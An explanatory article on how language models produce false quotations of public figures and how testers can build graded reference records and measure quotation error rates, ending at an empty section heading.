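# Measuring how language models fabricate and misattribute quotations from real public figures

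## What counts as a false quotation and how a model comes to write one

In 2025 the broadcaster Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The answer quoted Justin Trudeau, Canada's prime minister when the US tariffs began, as denouncing a "stupid trade war". Trudeau's actual words about the tariffs, at a press conference in Ottawa on 4 March, were "this is a very dumb thing to do".

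ChatGPT's answer appears in the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of errors. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) compiled it from their joint study of how chatbots answer questions about the news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025). Trudeau's sentence comes from Global News' *Read the transcript of Justin Trudeau's response to Trump's tariffs*.

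Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, often quote politicians, scientists and other public figures, and some of these quotations are false. A *false quotation* is any quotation credited to a real person that misstates the words or the speaker. It may be a *fabricated quotation*, words that nobody is known to have said or written; an *altered quotation*, a genuine statement with its wording changed; or a *misattributed quotation*, genuine words credited to someone who did not say them. Testers measure how often a model produces false quotations by comparing its output with a *reference record*, which consists of the recordings, transcripts, texts and quotation dictionaries that preserve what people said.

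### What quotation marks tell a reader

A direct quotation gives the speaker's own words inside quotation marks: Trudeau said, "this is a very dumb thing to do." A paraphrase, or indirect quotation, gives the content in the reporter's words: Trudeau said that the tariffs were foolish. A partial quotation puts only some of the speaker's words in quotation marks, and the rest of the sentence is the reporter's: Trudeau called the tariffs "very dumb". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) calls the partial form "mixed quotation" and counts it among the most common kinds, especially in newspapers. The quoted words help state what Trudeau thought and also report which words he used.

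Quotation marks require the speaker's exact words, not synonyms. In the encyclopedia's example, "bachelor" has eight letters and "unmarried man" does not, though the two mean the same. If Trudeau's word for the tariffs was "dumb", a reporter may fairly write that he thought them stupid, but putting quotation marks around "stupid" makes the sentence an altered quotation.

The U.S. Supreme Court described how readers rely on quotation marks in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), where the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued over quotations in a magazine article by the journalist Janet Malcolm. The Court reasoned that quotation marks generally indicate that a passage reproduces the speaker's words verbatim, not the author's interpretation of them. They lend authority to the statement and let readers judge the speaker for themselves instead of depending on the author's description. *Quotes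 and Attribution*, a journalism textbook chapter, states more bluntly that direct quotes reflect the exact words of the source.

Practice is a little looser than the rule. Malcolm defended the quotations as "almost word for word", with "almost" covering corrected syntax, but the Online News Association's ethics guide lists "fixing" a speaker's grammar among the danger zones of quoting. There is less dispute about stitching together fragments from different parts of an interview into one sentence. *Handle Quotations with Care*, a memo for producers at the American public broadcaster PBS, rules this out even when the result sounds like something the speaker might have said.

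Trudeau's remark shows how easily a partial quotation can turn into a false one. Trudeau was paraphrasing the *Wall Street Journal*, which he credited. A footnote in American Rhetoric's transcript of his *Address to the Nation on U.S. Near-Universal Tariffs Against Canada* (2025) traces the point to an editorial that had called the tariffs the "dumbest" in history. PBS carried an Associated Press story that quoted Trudeau's sentence directly, under a headline about a "very dumb" trade war, with only the adjective in quotation marks. Extending the marks to include "trade war" and changing the adjective would produce something very close to ChatGPT's version. Radio-Canada's evaluator suspected that the error arose in a similar way, since several outlets had reported Trudeau denouncing a "stupid" trade war. That guess is plausible, but nobody has traced ChatGPT's answer to a particular article.

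### Four ways for a quotation to fail

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* sorts errors with direct quotations into four categories.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated quotes | The words are an invention | Gemini reported a description of Hungary's Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", a phrase missing from the source it cited |
| Altered quotes | The speaker said something similar, in other words | ChatGPT gave Trudeau the phrase "stupid trade war" |
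| Inaccurate or misleading speaker attribution | The answer names the wrong speaker, or describes the right one misleadingly | ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with "balanced and fair", the words of the Ukrainian minister Yulia Svyrydenko |
| Inappropriate signposting | The answer does not show which words are verbatim | Perplexity mixed direct quotes with paraphrase and left out the quotation marks |

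These categories come from journalists checking answers against cited articles, and they do not exactly match the definitions above. For example, the phrase about Orbán is a bad quotation in that answer because it does not appear in the cited source, but someone may have used it elsewhere. The toolkit's wording, that the phrase "appears to be fabricated", is therefore suitably cautious. A tester would have to search much further than one article before calling it a fabricated quotation in the strict sense.

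The attribution category also covers more than misattribution. In one of its examples, Perplexity quoted a "commentator" without mentioning that the person was a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance. That answer leaves out something important, but it doesn't name the wrong speaker. Missing quotation marks are more a question of plagiarism than of falsehood, because the answer uses someone's words without saying so. Putting quotation marks around a paraphrase, however, does produce a false quotation.

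The four categories do not cover an exact quotation, credited to the right person, that misleads because the writer removed its context. For example, the PBS memo warns producers against placing a genuine answer after a question the interviewer did not ask. A test that compares only words and names will pass such a quotation.

A quotation can also be both altered and unattributed. When asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, Perplexity produced a quotation ending with the claim that "EU membership criteria remain unmet" and named no speaker. The quotation came from the European Parliament, whose actual wording was that the criteria "are not up for negotiation". The toolkit lists the case under altered quotes but describes its categories as "not mutually exclusive", so adding them up to get a total will count such a sentence more than once.

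### How a language model writes a sentence

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as *tokens*, short strings of characters that are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the program processes an enormous quantity of text. At each point it computes a probability for every token that might come next, then adjusts its internal numbers, the *parameters*, so that the actual next token would have received a slightly higher probability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe the result as an approximation to the distribution of the training text. A second stage, post-training, turns the model into an assistant that answers questions.

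The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

To write text, the program computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice usually involves chance, a step called *sampling*, and two settings control it. *Temperature* (T) sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The program raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one, so a T below 1 favours the more likely tokens. *Nucleus sampling* then keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold.

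*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can name a quotation's author, using a temperature of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.95 to imitate ordinary use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has just written *Trudeau called the tariffs* and an opening quotation mark, and gives "very" a probability of 50%, "dumb" 30% and "stupid" 20%. At a temperature of 0.7, these become about 57%, 28% and 15%. The top two total about 85%, which is below the 95% threshold, so "stupid" can still be chosen and appears in roughly one answer in seven. The same question can therefore produce a true quotation on one run and a false one on the next, so Berman and colleagues averaged their results over three answers to every prompt.

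In this procedure, a model generates the words inside quotation marks the same way it generates any other text, without looking up a quotation. Its parameters capture many regularities, such as the vocabulary that tends to follow a politician's name, the rhythm of a press conference and the habit of putting short, sharp phrases in quotation marks, but they hold no list of statements with speakers and dates. The model can combine these regularities into a sentence that sounds like Trudeau whether or not he ever said it.

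Kalai and colleagues give a simpler example of this. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in July, June and January, but his birthday is in autumn. Each answer had the right form because a model can learn how dates are written from other dates, but it can't learn a particular person's birthday that way. Kalai and colleagues did not study quotations, but whether a certain senator used a certain adjective on a certain day seems to be a similar kind of fact.

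Researchers disagree about how much word-by-word prediction is to blame. Shao (2025) argues in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that false output will persist as long as models work by predicting the next token. Kalai and colleagues reply, in effect, that people also speak one word at a time. In their analysis, the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language at all, and would arise even if every training text were true. On either account, the ability that lets a model write new sentences also lets it invent quotations.

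Four terms describe what can happen when someone asks a model for a quotation.

Kalai and colleagues use *hallucination* in its usual sense of plausible but false output. They also mention a common alternative definition, output with no basis in the training data or the prompt. The two definitions can classify the same quotation differently. Quote aggregators, websites that collect short sayings under famous names and often give no original source, credit Winston Churchill with many lines of doubtful origin. A model that repeats a false one from its training data has hallucinated by the first definition but not by the second. Checking quotations against the reference record avoids this problem because a false quotation counts as false wherever the model got it.

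*Memorisation* means that a model reproduces a passage from its training text word for word, or nearly so. It allows a model to quote a famous speech correctly without being given the text, but it can equally lead the model to repeat a popular misquotation.

In *retrieval*, the system searches for documents and adds them to the prompt so that the model can copy from them. A *memory test* is run without retrieval, and a *source-based test* is run with it. Retrieval helps but does not guarantee a correct quotation. For example, ChatGPT attributed Svyrydenko's words to Zelensky even though the source it cited had the right name.

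*Abstention* means that the model declines to give a quotation or a speaker, or answers that it does not know. Berman and colleagues sometimes asked a model directly who wrote a quotation, and sometimes asked it only to summarise the context in which the author wrote the words. In the second case, the answer may discuss the quotation without naming its author, even when the prompt supplies the name. They call this *suppression*. It is not a false quotation, because the answer gets neither the words nor the speaker wrong, but it is not abstention either, because the model was not asked for a name. A tester who counts every nameless answer as abstention will mix up the two behaviours.

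### Invented words that the user asked for

People also ask models to invent speech, such as a parody of a president, a debate between two dead physicists, or a draft in a senator's style. The output may put quotation marks and a real name on words that are entirely invented, but scoring it as an error would be odd. The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar allowance for human writers in *Masson*. It cited a California case about a television reviewer who had printed an imaginary conversation between a station vice president and a producer. The California court found that no reasonable reader would have thought the lines were real. Invented quotations in docudrama and historical fiction can be acceptable for the same reason, provided the reader has some clue to what kind of work it is.

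We can judge an invented quotation by what the user asked for. Invention is appropriate if the user wanted something Trudeau might say, but it is a failure if the user wanted something he did say, or asked an ordinary question that the model answered with a quotation. Shao similarly distinguishes falsehoods that people initiate, through deception or flawed prompts, from hallucinations, over which the user has little control. Some cases are harder to classify. Someone who asks for Albert Einstein's best remark about the internet has asked for a real quotation, though none can exist, and a model that supplies one has fabricated it. A harmless parody can also become a false quotation if someone copies it out of the conversation without the label marking it as parody.

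### Why quotations are easier to check than most claims

In the same speech, Trudeau said that the trade war would harm American families. Economists could argue for years about whether that is true, but it takes about a minute to check whether he said it, because the attribution specifies a speaker, a date and a string of words, and transcripts of the speech exist. Much of what a model writes can't be checked this way. Shao points out that models readily answer questions on which the science is unsettled and no credible ground truth exists.

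A word-for-word check can also show that a published correction differs from the best-documented version of a remark. The toolkit gives Trudeau's original phrasing as "It's a very stupid thing to do," but the Global News and American Rhetoric transcripts and the Associated Press story all have "dumb". The toolkit gives no date for its version, so it may come from another occasion. The wording could also have changed in translation into French and back, since Radio-Canada broadcasts in French. Neither explanation changes the verdict on ChatGPT.

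A single transcript may not be enough to check a quotation. American Rhetoric's text of Trudeau's address includes the sentence "We stuck to our word," but Global News' text omits the passage that contains it. A tester with only the Global News page would mark that genuine sentence as a fabrication. Finding a quotation in a reliable record establishes that it is real, but failing to find it is much weaker evidence that it was fabricated.

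Much speech was never recorded, or the record has been lost. The record in *Masson* was unusually rich, with more than 40 hours of taped interviews, but Malcolm maintained that some conversations took place off tape, on walks, in cars and while the recorder was broken, and that the handwritten notes were thrown away after being typed. Masson denied that Malcolm had taken notes at all. Comparing wording cannot resolve such a dispute, nor can it verify private remarks by public figures or most of what anyone said before sound recording.

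A translated quotation can be checked for accuracy only against the original language. Trudeau gave parts of the address in French, and American Rhetoric prints those parts in the interpreter's English, including the judgement that the tariffs are "a very bad idea". Another interpreter might have chosen different words without making a mistake, so a model whose English differs from the printed version has not necessarily altered what Trudeau said.

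## Establishing what a person really said

A tester builds a reference record by checking, for each quotation, whether the named person said or wrote those exact words. The tester has to check the words and the name together, because a genuine quotation can be attributed to the wrong person.

### From a quotation to a grade

The work has five steps.

1. Collect the candidate quotations. For each one, write down the exact words, the language, the named speaker and any date or occasion. When checking a model's output, the candidates are whatever the model put in quotation marks. For a memory test the tester chooses them, preferably from transcripts and books and not from lists of famous sayings.
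2. Search for the earliest appearance of the words under any name, using fragments and variants as well as the full sentence.
3. Locate a recording or the first publication, and read the whole passage instead of a search engine's snippet.
4. Check the speaker and the date. The speaker may be repeating someone else's line, and the database may have the wrong year.
5. Assign a grade, and keep enough notes for another person to repeat the search.

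The five grades below are a working proposal, not an established standard.

| Grade | What the search turned up |
|---|---|
| Primary source found | A recording of the person, or a text the person wrote or approved, contains the words |
| Contemporary report only | Someone reported the words at the time, but no recording or text from the speaker has turned up |
| Later secondary source only | The earliest source that credits the person dates from long afterwards |
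| Traced to someone else | Good evidence shows that another person used the words first |
| Not found | No source credits the person, and no earlier author has turned up |

### What each kind of source is worth

Audio and video are the best evidence of spoken words if the tester knows the file's source and has the whole passage, but they can't settle every dispute. In 2024 President Joe Biden responded to a comedian who had called Puerto Rico a "floating island of garbage" at a Trump rally. According to the Associated Press article *White House altered record of Biden's 'garbage' remarks despite stenographer concerns*, the official stenographers wrote "The only garbage I see floating out there is his supporters". The press office released "supporter's" instead, which aides said referred to the comedian, not Trump's voters. The two words sound identical, so listening again won't show which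 one Biden meant. A tester should accept either spelling and note the dispute. A press-office transcript is still weaker evidence than a stenographer's, because the office has an interest in how the speaker comes across.

Parliamentary records are easy to search, but editors tidy them. The staff of Hansard, the official report of the UK Parliament, call it "substantially verbatim" and remove repetitions and obvious mistakes. In *Speech in the British Hansard* (2023), the linguist Marc Alexander describes these edits, based partly on shadowing the reporters. They cut fillers such as "I mean", reduce "very very" to one "very", and drop "I think" where it expresses no real doubt. "Give an assurance to" generally becomes "assure". An exact quotation from Hansard may therefore not match the video, or vice versa, so the tester should store both wordings where both exist.

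These edits rarely touch the substance. Alexander finds that since 1909 Hansard has preserved the main content words very well, and Cribb and Rochford, in *Spoken Political Discourse as Represented in the Hansard Proceedings*, call it "fairly robust" after studying Prime Minister's Questions. But the edits can change facts. In the House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Hansard's editor, Jack Homer, gave the example of an MP who says a constituent turns 100 tomorrow when the birthday is the day after. Hansard would correct that silently, but it would refuse to correct a slip in a question that a minister had already answered on the same terms.

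Official records sometimes omit words that were spoken. *Unfit for Hansard?* (Feldman, 2025) describes wartime censorship, and a 2008 heckle that Hansard credited to the wrong MP before the Speaker had it removed. Westminster Brief's *Points of Order* (2025) covers a more recent dispute. The MP Zarah Sultana told the Commons that recordings of an earlier speech contained the sentence "We are all Palestine Action", spoken in full before the Chair intervened. By Sultana's account, Hansard first left out the last word and then deleted the sentence. The Commons gives priority to the written report, and Hansard (1991) includes a Speaker's ruling that tape recordings "are not a check on the Official Report". A tester should instead give priority to the recording.

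Before 1909, private publishers compiled most of Hansard from newspaper reports, largely as third-person summaries, and many of the first-person passages came from the speakers' own notes. Alexander identifies two exceptions, from 1889 to early 1892 and from 1898 to early 1899, when shorthand reporters supplied first-person text. A Victorian speech in Hansard usually deserves the grade "contemporary report only", unless the speaker is known to have revised it, which Hansard for a time marked with an asterisk. Most pages from before 2010 are scans, with errors that can cause a search to miss a phrase.

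Other legislatures have different rules. US law requires the Congressional Record to be "substantially verbatim," according to the House practice manual from the Government Publishing Office. But the House often agrees to insert extra material, so a passage in the Record is not proof that anyone spoke it aloud. Under the Parliament of Australia's *Hansard Mission Statement*, editors should make chamber speeches readable but mostly keep committee witnesses' exact words.

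For scientists, a signed letter or a single-author paper is a primary source for what the person wrote. A paper with several authors cannot show which of them wrote a given sentence. Lectures need more care because speakers may depart from their text. The statistician Robert Giffen read a paper in Hobart in January 1892, and the *Economic Journal* printed it that year. The printed text establishes what Giffen wrote and makes it likely but not certain that the audience heard the same sentences. Private notes can be even vaguer. *Lies, Damned Lies and Statistics*, a University of York history of that saying, reprints the biologist T. H. Huxley's minute of an 1885 dinner where the talk turned to "liars, d—d liars, and experts", but the minute does not name the person who made the joke.

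Quotation dictionaries and websites can save weeks of searching, but the evidence is in the sources they cite. The librarian Fred Shapiro edited *The Yale Book of Quotations* (2006, revised in 2021), which gives the earliest source he could find for more than 12,000 quotations. He traced the remark that Ginger Rogers did everything Fred Astaire did, "backwards and in high heels", to a 1982 comic strip and confirmed it with the cartoonist. Even a careful entry gives only the earliest use known so far; for "There ain't no such thing as a free lunch", the book gave a forerunner from 1942, and Shapiro later reported one from 1938.

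Quote Investigator, Garson O'Toole's website, publishes the evidence for each saying so that readers can check it. It also builds on other people's searches, so its agreement with another researcher may not be independent confirmation. Wikiquote, which is edited by volunteers, has sections headed "Disputed" and "Misattributed" on the pages for many famous people. An entry in either section is a good reason to investigate further, and its footnotes may lead to the real source. A quotation's absence from those sections doesn't show that it is genuine, since editors may not have checked it.

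Large collections of news quotations are most useful for finding contemporary reports. *Quotebank* (Vaucher, Spitz and colleagues, 2021) contains 178 million distinct quotations, which a program extracted from 162 million English news articles published between 2008 and 2020. *Quote Erat Demonstrandum* (Vuković, Arora and colleagues, 2022) presents a search page for the collection, with links to the original articles, and lists its size as 235 million quotations from 196 million articles. The higher quotation count probably includes repeats, because Vaucher and colleagues had 235 million passages before they merged duplicates.

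Quotebank's 86.9% accuracy is the share of test passages in which the program picked the same speaker as human readers, or correctly picked nobody. Vaucher and colleagues excluded passages that were ambiguous or contained no real quotation. They did not measure how many quotations the program missed, and the figure does not show whether the newspaper quoted the speaker correctly. On a later poster, Vuković and colleagues call the extraction of attributed quotes "far-from-perfect".

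Two design choices also limit what Quotebank can confirm. The program could attribute quotations only to people whom the database Wikidata listed as alive when the news collection began, which rules out Einstein. It also skipped quotations shorter than six tokens, which excludes a partial quotation such as "very dumb".

### "Lies, damned lies, and statistics"

In an autobiographical passage he dictated in 1904, Mark Twain said there are three kinds of lies: "lies, damned lies, and statistics." He called this a "remark attributed to Disraeli", meaning Benjamin Disraeli, the British prime minister who died in 1881. Phrase Finder's *lies damned lies and statistics* reports that no version has been found in Disraeli's published works or letters.

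The trail on the University of York's page starts with a joke about courtroom witnesses. In November 1885 the journal *Nature* quoted a lawyer who had sorted them into "simple liars, damned liars, and experts". In June 1891 T. Mackay wrote to the *National Observer* that there were three kinds of falsehood, a fib, a downright lie and statistics, and presented this as other people's wit. That October a reader of the magazine *Notes and Queries* asked who had said it first, and newspapers reported the politician Charles Dilke using a similar line. Arthur Balfour, a future prime minister, used the "d—d lies" version at a meeting in June 1892 and called it an old saying. The earliest attribution to Disraeli that York's author has found is in a letter to *The Times* in July 1895, whose writer said only "I think Lord Beaconsfield said".

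A search for Twain's exact sentence would miss most of these versions of the saying. Mackay and Dilke spoke of fibs, Giffen used "outrageous lies", the *Manchester Guardian* printed "d—d lies", and the *New York Times* "blank lies".

Dates also cause trouble. Goranson (2007), in *"lies, damned lies, and statistics" 1856??*, explained that Google Books had supplied the wrong date and title page for a supposed 1856 find, which was actually much later. Mackay dated his letter 8 June, and the newspaper printed it on 13 June. The samyoung.co.nz page *lies damned lies and statistics* (2025) faults Quote Investigator for giving the later date instead of the earlier one, but a good record would include both.

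Disraeli's grade is "later secondary source only". The known uses begin in 1891, a decade after his death, so they cannot show that another person said it first and do not support the grade "traced to someone else". In January 1892 Giffen wrote that someone had "lately" adapted the joke from the one about experts, which would be odd if Disraeli had coined it before 1881. York's author considers the attribution "probably false", and that seems right. The tester should record this judgement beside the grade without raising the grade to fit it.

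A model's claim that Twain authored the saying is graded "traced to someone else", because others had used it more than ten years earlier and Twain credited Disraeli. But if the claim is only that Twain wrote the sentence in an autobiography, it is true and a primary source supports it. The evidence for Balfour's use is a contemporary report. Several newspapers carried it on the same day, but they may all have relied on one reporter, so they aren't necessarily independent witnesses.

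York's author once concluded that the saying "lies, damned lies, and statistics" came from the politician Leonard Courtney, who used it in 1895 and credited a "Wise Statesman". The author withdrew this because of a Royal Commission transcript from December 1892, in which a witness quoted a version of the saying to Courtney. Goranson (2004), in *lies--damned lies--and statistics*, points out that Courtney was imagining a future election, so the statesman may not have been a real person.

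### When the search finds nothing

In 1921 an accountant recalled reading the saying years earlier in the novelist James Payn's column in the *Illustrated London News*. York's author searched the electronic edition, found nothing relevant and concluded that the accountant was "presumably in error". That is a reasonable guess, but the search would also have missed the saying if the scan was poor or the wording slightly different. Such results are provisional, as the search for the saying's origin shows. In 2007 the oldest example Goranson knew of from the mailing list's archives was from 1892, but researchers have since found several from 1891.

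"Not found" therefore has to be a separate label from "fabricated". A tester can call a quotation fabricated with some confidence when the record should contain it but doesn't, for instance when a model attributes the words to a particular speech and a complete recording of that speech lacks them. Even then, the tester has shown only that the person didn't say the words on that occasion.

The tester should write the search protocol before seeing any results. It should list the archives, the languages, the rules for making search terms, the time allowed for each quotation and when to stop searching. Otherwise a searcher who thinks a quotation sounds invented may give up early and treat the lack of results as confirmation. York's page names the archives behind its negative results, including *The Times*, *The Economist*, JSTOR and British parliamentary papers, so readers can see which sources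 remain unsearched.

A second searcher should repeat the work without knowing the first one's grade or which model produced the quotation. Disagreement is common even on easier tasks, where nobody has to search an archive for the passage. Vaucher and colleagues had three crowd workers read each of 1,500 news passages and identify the speaker of a marked quotation. At least two agreed in 93.3% of cases, but overall agreement was only moderate, at 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

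The remaining doubt belongs in the result, as a range. Suppose a model gives N quotations. The tester shows that F of them are false, because a good source has different words or a different speaker, and U remain unresolved. The share of false quotations then lies between two bounds:

lower bound = F / N

upper bound = (F + U) / N

For example, suppose a model gives 200 quotations. The tester confirms 130 and shows that 24 are false. The tester finds only a later secondary source for another 10 and can't find the remaining 36, so U is 46. The lower bound is 24/200, or 12%, and the upper bound is 70/200, or 35%. Publishing only one bound would mean assuming that the 46 unresolved quotations are all real (12%) or all false (35%).

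The tester can narrow the range by measuring how often the searchers miss genuine quotations. Suppose the tester secretly adds 50 quotations known to be genuine to the searchers' list, and they find 45. If they also find 90% of the model's genuine quotations, then the 130 they confirmed are 90% of about 144. That leaves about 56 false ones, or 28%. If the planted quotations were easier to find than the model's genuine ones, 28% is too high.

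### Translations and thin records

The record for a translated quotation needs both the original words, with their grade, and each published English version, with its translator. A fluent speaker should suggest several phrasings in the original language that could be translated as the model's English, and the searcher should look for each of them.

The statistics joke may have a French ancestor that an English search would miss. In 1964 the biostatistician Colin White traced it to the physiologist François Magendie, who died in 1855. The French text behind White's claim has a line in which lying and perjury reach their superlative in statistics, but it does not explicitly credit Magendie. A tester who relied on White's English account would attribute the joke to Magendie more firmly than the French source supports.

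Some people have far more quotations on record than others. Quotebank contains about 1.5 million distinct quotations attributed to Barack Obama, while the average for its 918,286 speakers is about 194. A genuine remark by a minister in a small country, or by a scientist who rarely gives interviews, is much more likely to be marked "not found". The upper bound will be higher for obscure people even if the model is just as accurate about them. Testers should report results separately for people with extensive and sparse records, and compare models on the same people. Testing only well-documented people gives cleaner results, but they may not hold for anyone else.

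### Answer keys copied from quotation websites

If the builders of a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with an answer key) copy quotations and names from quote aggregators, the answer key will include the aggregators' mistakes. A model that learned from the same websites will tend to repeat those mistakes, which will count as correct. A model that answers that the origin is unknown will lose the point. A better-informed model can therefore score lower, because the benchmark measures agreement with popular belief.

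The quotation website WIST (2015) lists "lies, damned lies, and statistics" under Disraeli's name, with a note that he is "unlikely to be the originator". A program that copies only the quotation and the heading would put "Disraeli" in the answer key without the warning. Checking a second website might not help, since it may have copied the same name.

An answer key built from Quotebank would be flawed in a different way, because Quotebank's program named the wrong speaker about 13% of the time in testing. At that rate, a model that always named the right speaker would be marked wrong on roughly one quotation in eight.

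To fix this, benchmark developers should grade each quotation and include in the answer key only those with a primary source. If the benchmark includes sayings of uncertain origin, an answer that explains the uncertainty should count as correct. For an existing benchmark, a tester can grade a random sample of the key by the procedure above and publish the share that fails, so that readers know how far to trust the scores.

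## Comparing the wording and calculating error rates

With a graded reference record, a tester can score a model's output by finding each quotation, locating the closest passage in the record, and checking the words and the speaker. The field has no standard method for this. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on models that back up their text with evidence and counts 300 evaluation metrics, but only 13% of the papers dealt with quoting the evidence. Two testers can therefore get different error rates from the same answers, so each should publish their matching rules and formulas with the result.

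### From raw output to a verdict

A program first extracts each quotation and the name attached to it. Quotation marks are not enough to identify quotations, because they also surround titles and ironic uses of a word, and some models set long quotations as indented blocks without marks. The text may refer to the speaker only as "she", two sentences before the quotation. The count excludes any quotation the program misses.

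*IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that shows how hard this step is. Teams built software to find and check verses of the Quran and hadiths (reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words and deeds) in Arabic answers from six models. The best system at finding the passages scored 90% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed text and wrongly marked text, while a rule-based system scored 67%. Before trusting an extraction program, a tester should mark the quotations in a sample of answers by hand and report how many of them the program found.

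The next step, *normalisation*, removes differences that don't matter, such as those in quotation mark style, dash length, capitalisation, spacing, and British or American spelling. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to support medical answers with verbatim quotations from clinical guidelines. Only 44.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched the source character for character, but 69.0% passed once the program allowed for formatting and ellipses. Nearly all of the gain came from formatting, so a raw comparison would have counted almost a quarter of that model's quotations as altered because of trivial differences.

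Normalisation can also erase real differences in wording. A program that deletes apostrophes can't distinguish "supporters" from "supporter's", the two disputed versions of Biden's "garbage" remark. Ellipses need even more care. Zhang and colleagues accept a quotation with an ellipsis if the fragments around it appear in the source in the same order, ignoring fragments shorter than ten characters. Suppose a minister said "This government will never raise your taxes" and a model wrote "This government will … raise your taxes". Both fragments are long enough and in the right order, so the quotation passes. A tester should have someone read the omitted words, or at least limit how many an ellipsis may replace.

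The program then searches the record for the normalised quotation as one unbroken string. A match settles the wording, though not the speaker. If there is no match, the program looks for the most similar passage. *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025) uses three measures of similarity on legal texts:

- *Edit distance* is the smallest number of words that one must replace, insert or delete to turn one text into the other.
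- The *longest common subsequence* is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.
- *Shared word sequences*, or n-grams, are unbroken runs of n words that appear in both.

Edit distance grows with the length of a quotation, so testers usually divide it by the length of the longer text:

normalised edit distance = (replacements + insertions + deletions) / number of words in the longer text

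Suppose a model claims that Trudeau said "It's a very stupid thing to do" in the address of 4 March, but the transcripts have "this is a very dumb thing to do". If normalisation expands "it's" to "it is", both versions have eight words. Replacing "it" with "this" and "stupid" with "dumb" turns the model's version into the transcripts' version, so the edit distance is 2/8, or 0.25. The longest common subsequence is "is a very thing to do", which has six words. Each version contains six three-word sequences, and they share two, "is a very" and "thing to do". If the program leaves "it's" as one word, the edit distance rises to 3/8, or 0.375, for the same answer.

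Near matching works on a large scale. *QUOTUS* (Niculae, Suen and colleagues, 2015) used word-by-word alignment to link quotations in news articles to the transcripts of 2,274 speeches by Barack Obama. To avoid chance matches, it required quotations to have at least six words and to match a speech from the previous seven days. Someone testing language models would have to drop the time limit, because models quote old speeches, and would need another method for partial quotations as short as "very dumb".

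If near matching fails, the program can search by meaning. It turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and compares the lists using *cosine similarity*, where 1 is the highest score. This method can find the source of a loose paraphrase or a retranslated sentence that shares few words with the original.

To check the speaker, Berman and colleagues searched each answer for the right name, including spelling variants and aliases, and sorted the answers into correct author, wrong author and no author. An alias list is essential because a model may call Disraeli "Lord Beaconsfield". But simple name matching can misclassify an answer that mentions someone without attributing the saying to them, such as "People often credit Disraeli, but there is no good evidence".

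People judge the remaining cases, such as partial matches, ambiguous speakers and possible translations. Software can help choose those cases. In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin combine seven model outputs for each religious quotation and withhold a verdict when the outputs disagree too much. A tester could send those quotations to a human judge.

### Why a similarity cutoff cannot give the verdict

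Many programs accept a quotation if its similarity to the source exceeds a cutoff, which varies widely between programs. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) requires a score of 95 out of 100, chosen after inspecting outputs at several settings. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) allows edits of up to 15% of the output's length, with a maximum of ten tokens. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system for judging how original a scientific paper is, counts a quotation as verified if its confidence score is above 0.6.

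The labels can also be misleading. The code in *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) labels a quotation "exact" at a similarity of 0.8, where similarity is 2M/T, M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number in both texts. Because the code compares the quotation with the whole passage, it can also reject verbatim quotations. A 60-character verbatim quotation from a 600-character passage scores at most 120/660, or 0.18, so the code labels it "inaccurate". A program should compare the quotation with the best-matching stretch of the passage instead.

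Even a well-designed cutoff fails when one word determines the meaning. Suppose a minister said, "We will not raise taxes on working families in this parliament or the next," and a model drops the "not". One word in 14 has changed, so the normalised edit distance is only 0.07, and the 2M/T similarity is 97%. Every cutoff above except the first would clearly accept the altered quotation, even though it reverses the minister's promise. The margin for the first cutoff is so narrow that the result depends on its exact formula.

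A harmless edit can produce a much larger distance than the missing "not". Hansard's editors usually change "I can give an assurance to the House" to "I can assure the House", which takes four edits to an eight-word sentence, a distance of 0.5. Any cutoff that accepts this change will also accept the missing "not".

Searching by meaning doesn't solve the problem. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), the statement that funding "may be available" had a similarity score of 0.96 with a version that said "may very well be available" and 0.98 with a negated version. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that embedding methods learn a word's meaning from the words around it, and a sentence and its negation share almost all their words. Further training on examples of negation improved results on negation tests, but a general-purpose embedding is still a poor way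 to check whether a quotation is faithful.

Testers should therefore use similarity only to find the passage. The program can then list the words that differ, and the tester can count any real difference inside the quotation marks as an alteration, unless the record contains both wordings. A separate column can show whether the change is minor or affects the meaning. A person should always review changes to negations, numbers, names and words such as "may" and "must". A scoring program can't determine whether a change is material in the legal sense, which is a separate question from whether it affects the meaning.

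Cutoffs can also decide which model appears more accurate. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 academic references from ten models against three databases and counted a reference as real if its match score reached 80 out of 100. At that cutoff, 23.3% of GPT-5-nano's references and 33.5% of Llama 4 Maverick's counted as invented. When Naser lowered the cutoff to 65, the figures fell to 17.8% and 11.8%, so Llama 4 Maverick appeared more accurate. Any test with a cutoff has the same weakness, including tests of quotations. Testers should choose the cutoff on a separate practice sample and report the results at several settings.

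### Defining the rates

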